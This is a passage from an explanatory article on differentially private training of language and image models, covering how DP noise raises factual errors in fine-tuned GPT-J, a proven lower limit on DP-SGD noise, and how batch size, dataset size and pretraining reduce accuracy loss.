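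Five graduate students checked claims from 30 of the AI articles by hand. Among the 15 articles on which both versions of GPT-J had scored well, the source supported 54 percent of the claims from the version without privacy and 32 percent of those from the version with ε = 16. The students often disagreed with the automatic checker about individual claims, so the exact percentages in the table are uncertain, but the private models had more errors by both methods.

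Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. On the science articles, the model with ε = 16 often had better perplexity than the one trained without differential privacy, yet it got fewer facts right. A company that checks only perplexity could therefore release a model without noticing that it makes more things up.

Ramesh and colleagues suggest that noise causes these errors by spreading probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. GPT-J had difficulty learning new facts during private fine-tuning, but the process did not seem to damage its existing knowledge.

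They tested this by training GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Over 15 passes through the data, the model trained without noise learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it. At ε = 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total. But the training set had only about 580 sentences, so a large private model probably needs less repetition than this.

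Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a model that can't learn Alice's phone number from a single email can't reliably learn an obscure fact from a single article either. But the guarantee doesn't require the model to invent an answer. Ramesh and colleagues did not test whether further training the model to admit uncertainty would reduce the errors.

### A lower limit on the noise

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved that below a certain noise level, the worst-case guarantee is always weak. They considered one pass through shuffled data in M steps, with an attacker who sees every noisy update. At least one of these statements must be true:

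σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M), or

membership advantage ≥ ½ · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

They trained image classifiers on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10. With batches of 128, one pass through the photographs takes 390 steps. With that many steps, the largest membership advantage is at least 44 percentage points if σ is below 0.29. Random sampling has a similar limit, but the minimum advantage is somewhat smaller.

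This noise level does not make the training private. At σ = 0.29, epsilon is at least 19.5 after one pass and at least 219 after 25. Even this weak protection reduced accuracy after 25 passes from 82 to 43 percent.

That drop is larger than privacy requires. Ertan and van Dijk chose most of the training settings for a model without noise and kept them when they added it. In the example that Gomez and colleagues use, a different network reached 81.4 percent accuracy on the same photographs at ε = 8, with σ = 9.4. Its training added over 30 times as much noise to each sum of gradients and gave a far stronger guarantee, yet it was nearly twice as accurate.

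### Why larger batches and datasets help

Batch size explains much of this difference, because a larger batch divides the noise among more examples. The noise in the average gradient is about 0.0023C with σ = 0.29 and batches of 128, but about 0.0006C with σ = 9.4 and batches of about 16,400. However, the better result took far more computing, with about 655 passes through the data instead of 25.

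When σ is fairly large, μ is about q√T/σ under the add-or-remove relation. Since q is the batch size B divided by the number of records N, the noise in the average gradient is

σC/B ≈ C√T/(Nμ).

For the same μ and number of steps, ten times as many records therefore means a tenth of the noise. If the company had 330,000 emails instead of 33,000, it could use batches of 3,300 instead of 330. Each email would still have a 1 percent chance of entering a batch, so σ and the guarantee would stay the same. But the company would divide the noise by ten times as many emails.

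Batch size matters even though it does not appear on the right-hand side of the formula. Larger batches reduce T because the same number of passes takes fewer steps. The formula also fails for small batches. With batches of 33 emails, it would give a σ of only about 0.26 in the rare disease example. Alice's email would enter only about ten of the 10,000 batches, but in each it could contribute almost four times the typical noise. To hide her email, the company would need a larger σ than the formula gives.

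In Ertan and van Dijk's tests, noise reduced accuracy after 25 passes by 39 points with batches of 128, 18 points with batches of 512 and 6 points with batches of 4,096. But the largest batches allowed only 12 steps per pass, and even the model without noise reached just 55 percent accuracy. Large batches help only if the developer can also run enough steps.

Google trained VaultGemma with batches of about 518,000 sequences on 2,048 specialized chips. It shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens, partly to make such large batches feasible.

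A company with 33,000 emails can lose less accuracy by starting from a model already trained on other data. In results that Gomez and colleagues reproduce, an image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 reached 56.8 percent accuracy. One first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, reached 94.7 percent at the same epsilon. But as with any private fine-tuning, that epsilon doesn't cover the data used to train the base model.
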